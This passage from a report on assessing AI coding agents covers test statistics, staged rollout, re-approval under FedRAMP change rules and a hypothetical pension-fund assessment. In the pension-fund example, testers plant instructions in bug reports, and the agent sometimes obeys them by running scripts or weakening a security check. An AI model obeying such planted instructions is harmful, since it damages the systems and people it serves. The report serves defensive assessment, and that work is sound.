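An agent that resists all 300 attacks in a test may still have a weakness that works 1% of the time, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is below 5%, testers would need to show that each attempt succeeds less than about 0.05% of the time, which takes roughly 5,850 attempts without a single success. A computer can run that many overnight if the test is simple, but not if a person has to judge each result.

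Both formulas also assume that real attacks resemble the tested ones. Repeating a weak attack five thousand times proves very little, as the jump from 11% to 81% shows. Because an agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing it with different tools, degrees of autonomy and environments.

It helps to count how often the agent attempts the planted task separately from how often the attempt does harm. For example, a firewall that blocks unknown addresses stops a fooled model from sending files to an attacker's server, even though it doesn't make the model harder to fool.

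### Limited rollout

An agent that passes the assessment should still start with a few users. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend increasing access and autonomy in stages, and reducing them after failures. ANSSI and BSI suggest tracking measures such as the amount of new code and the security team's workload, because programmers who write faster can overwhelm the people who check their work.

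A rollout reveals common problems much better than rare ones. If 15 people use an agent every day for 60 working days without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 working days in a group of that size, by the 3/*n* rule.

The assessor can also use the rollout to check whether human approval is realistic. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). At ten seconds per request, an agent that asks for permission 120 times a day takes up 20 minutes of someone's time, and ten seconds isn't enough to read a long script. If approvals during the rollout are this rushed, the assessor shouldn't count them as a safeguard.

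### Re-approval when the tool changes

A common objection to these assessments is that they go out of date almost immediately. Claude Code went from version 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 between 2 April and the end of June 2026, which is more than one release a day if Anthropic used every version number. The model behind an agent can also change while the program on the developer's machine stays the same.

FedRAMP used to make providers ask permission for significant changes. In February it introduced an optional alternative that only requires them to notify the government (FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). The current version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), becomes mandatory in January 2027 for already certified services, with a grace period. Providers themselves decide which category a change belongs to and must record how they decided.

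| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary patches | Nothing |
| Adaptive | A new model in an approved AI service, if no new service receives federal data | Notify within 10 business days afterwards |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way | Notify 30 and again 10 business days before, then again afterwards |
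| Change of certification class | A move to another class | Undergo a new assessment |

These rules suit ordinary cloud software, where a replacement part usually does the same job as the old one, but models are less predictable. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently from Mythos 5. That change was an improvement, but the next might not be, and an agency might not learn of it for up to two weeks.

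Government platforms do change models in this way. In August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available through the already authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack (Kelley, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). By 9 September, Anthropic had also added a new model to its government platform (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*, 2026).

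Adding Codex to a chat service is harder to classify. Codex opens files and runs commands, so it handles an agency's data differently from a chatbot. This suggests that the change belongs in the transformative category, which requires 30 business days' notice. OpenAI said it would add features through the notification process but did not specify a category.

The objection is strong against any approval based on test results, because a new model makes those results unreliable, but much weaker against approval based on limits outside the agent. For example, a one-hour token still expires after an hour, whichever model uses it. The product's own sandbox is a borderline case because an update can alter it, so a container that the organisation controls is safer to rely on.

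This suggests two levels of re-approval. When the model or program changes, testers can rerun the injection tests automatically. The old attacks are only a minimum check, because a new model may have its own weaknesses, so testers also need to add new attacks from time to time. When the agent gets new tools, credentials or data, the assessor must return to the inventory and work through the steps again.

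### A hypothetical assessment from inventory to decision

Imagine a pension fund whose 60 programmers want to use a coding agent. All the figures here are invented.

**Inventory.** A scan of work laptops finds that nine programmers already run an agent through personal accounts. The fund chooses one product and version to assess.

**Data flows.** The agent would read the fund's code and its public bug tracker, where anyone can comment. It would send file contents to the vendor, whose business contract prohibits training on them.

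**Credentials.** The assessor finds that the agent, when run on an ordinary laptop, could reach a test database containing copies of real members' records. The fund deletes the copies and moves the agent into a container with a token that lasts one hour and gives access to one repository.

**Components.** The container can install packages only from the fund's own server, which holds approved versions. The assessor turns off plugins.

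**Logging.** In the reconstruction exercise, a colleague can't tell the agent's code changes from the programmer's. The fund then gives the agent its own account, and the exercise succeeds on the second try.

**Adversarial testing.** Testers plant four kinds of instruction in bug reports and run each 300 times.

| Planted task | Agent attempted it | Attempt did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Send a configuration file to a stranger | 0 | 0 |
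| Download and run a script | 6 | 0, because the firewall blocked the download |
| Install an unapproved package | 3 | 0, because the package server didn't have it |
| Weaken a security check in the code | 12 | 3, because reviewers missed the change |

The deciding result is in the last row, where three failures in 300 give a failure rate of 1%. An attacker who could get the agent to read 100 such comments would therefore have about a 63% chance of getting a flaw into the fund's software. Somebody would probably notice 100 strange comments, but the fund doesn't want its payment system to depend on that.

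The fund decides not to allow the agent on the payment system. It authorises 15 programmers to use the agent for three months on two internal websites, provided the agent runs inside the container and cannot read comments from outsiders. The fund will repeat the 1,200 test runs if the agent gets a new model, and will carry out a new assessment if anyone requests plugins, broader tokens or access to members' data.

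Another assessor might have allowed the agent to work on the payment system if two people reviewed each change. Single reviewers here missed a quarter of the planted flaws. If two reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss about one flaw in sixteen. But two people who read the same plausible code tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be higher.

### Whether bans push staff to personal accounts

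Critics of bans argue that staff will keep using the tools through personal accounts, where the employer has no contract, logs or control over settings. To reduce this risk, ANSSI and BSI recommend prohibiting private accounts for business software and giving developers an approved tool so that they have less reason to use their own.

The survey evidence for the argument is weak. The two agencies cite a 2023 Snyk survey, among other research, as evidence that some developers bypass security rules to use AI assistants. Snyk sells tools for securing code, so it benefits from concern about this, and the survey predates practical coding agents. It also shows only that some developers break rules, not that a ban makes them do so more often. Testing that would require comparing the use of personal accounts before and after a ban, or at similar companies with and without one.

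Chinese programmers got around Anthropic's restrictions through resellers, whereas Amazon's engineers openly campaigned for Claude Code. The Amazon case shows that a restriction can also lead to an argument with management, though some of the engineers may also have used the tool secretly.

An agent that an employee runs from a personal account on a home computer poses little risk to the employer if the computer has no work code or work logins on it. The risk grows when the employee copies a repository to that computer or signs in to a company system from it. An employer can prevent much of this by letting only managed devices connect to company systems, which works even if staff disagree with the ban.

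The argument is therefore a good reason to offer staff an approved tool, but not to approve an agent that has failed its assessment. At the imaginary pension fund, the nine programmers with personal accounts would be obvious candidates for the first 15 places, because they have shown that they want an agent. The fund could also ask them what they have been using theirs for.
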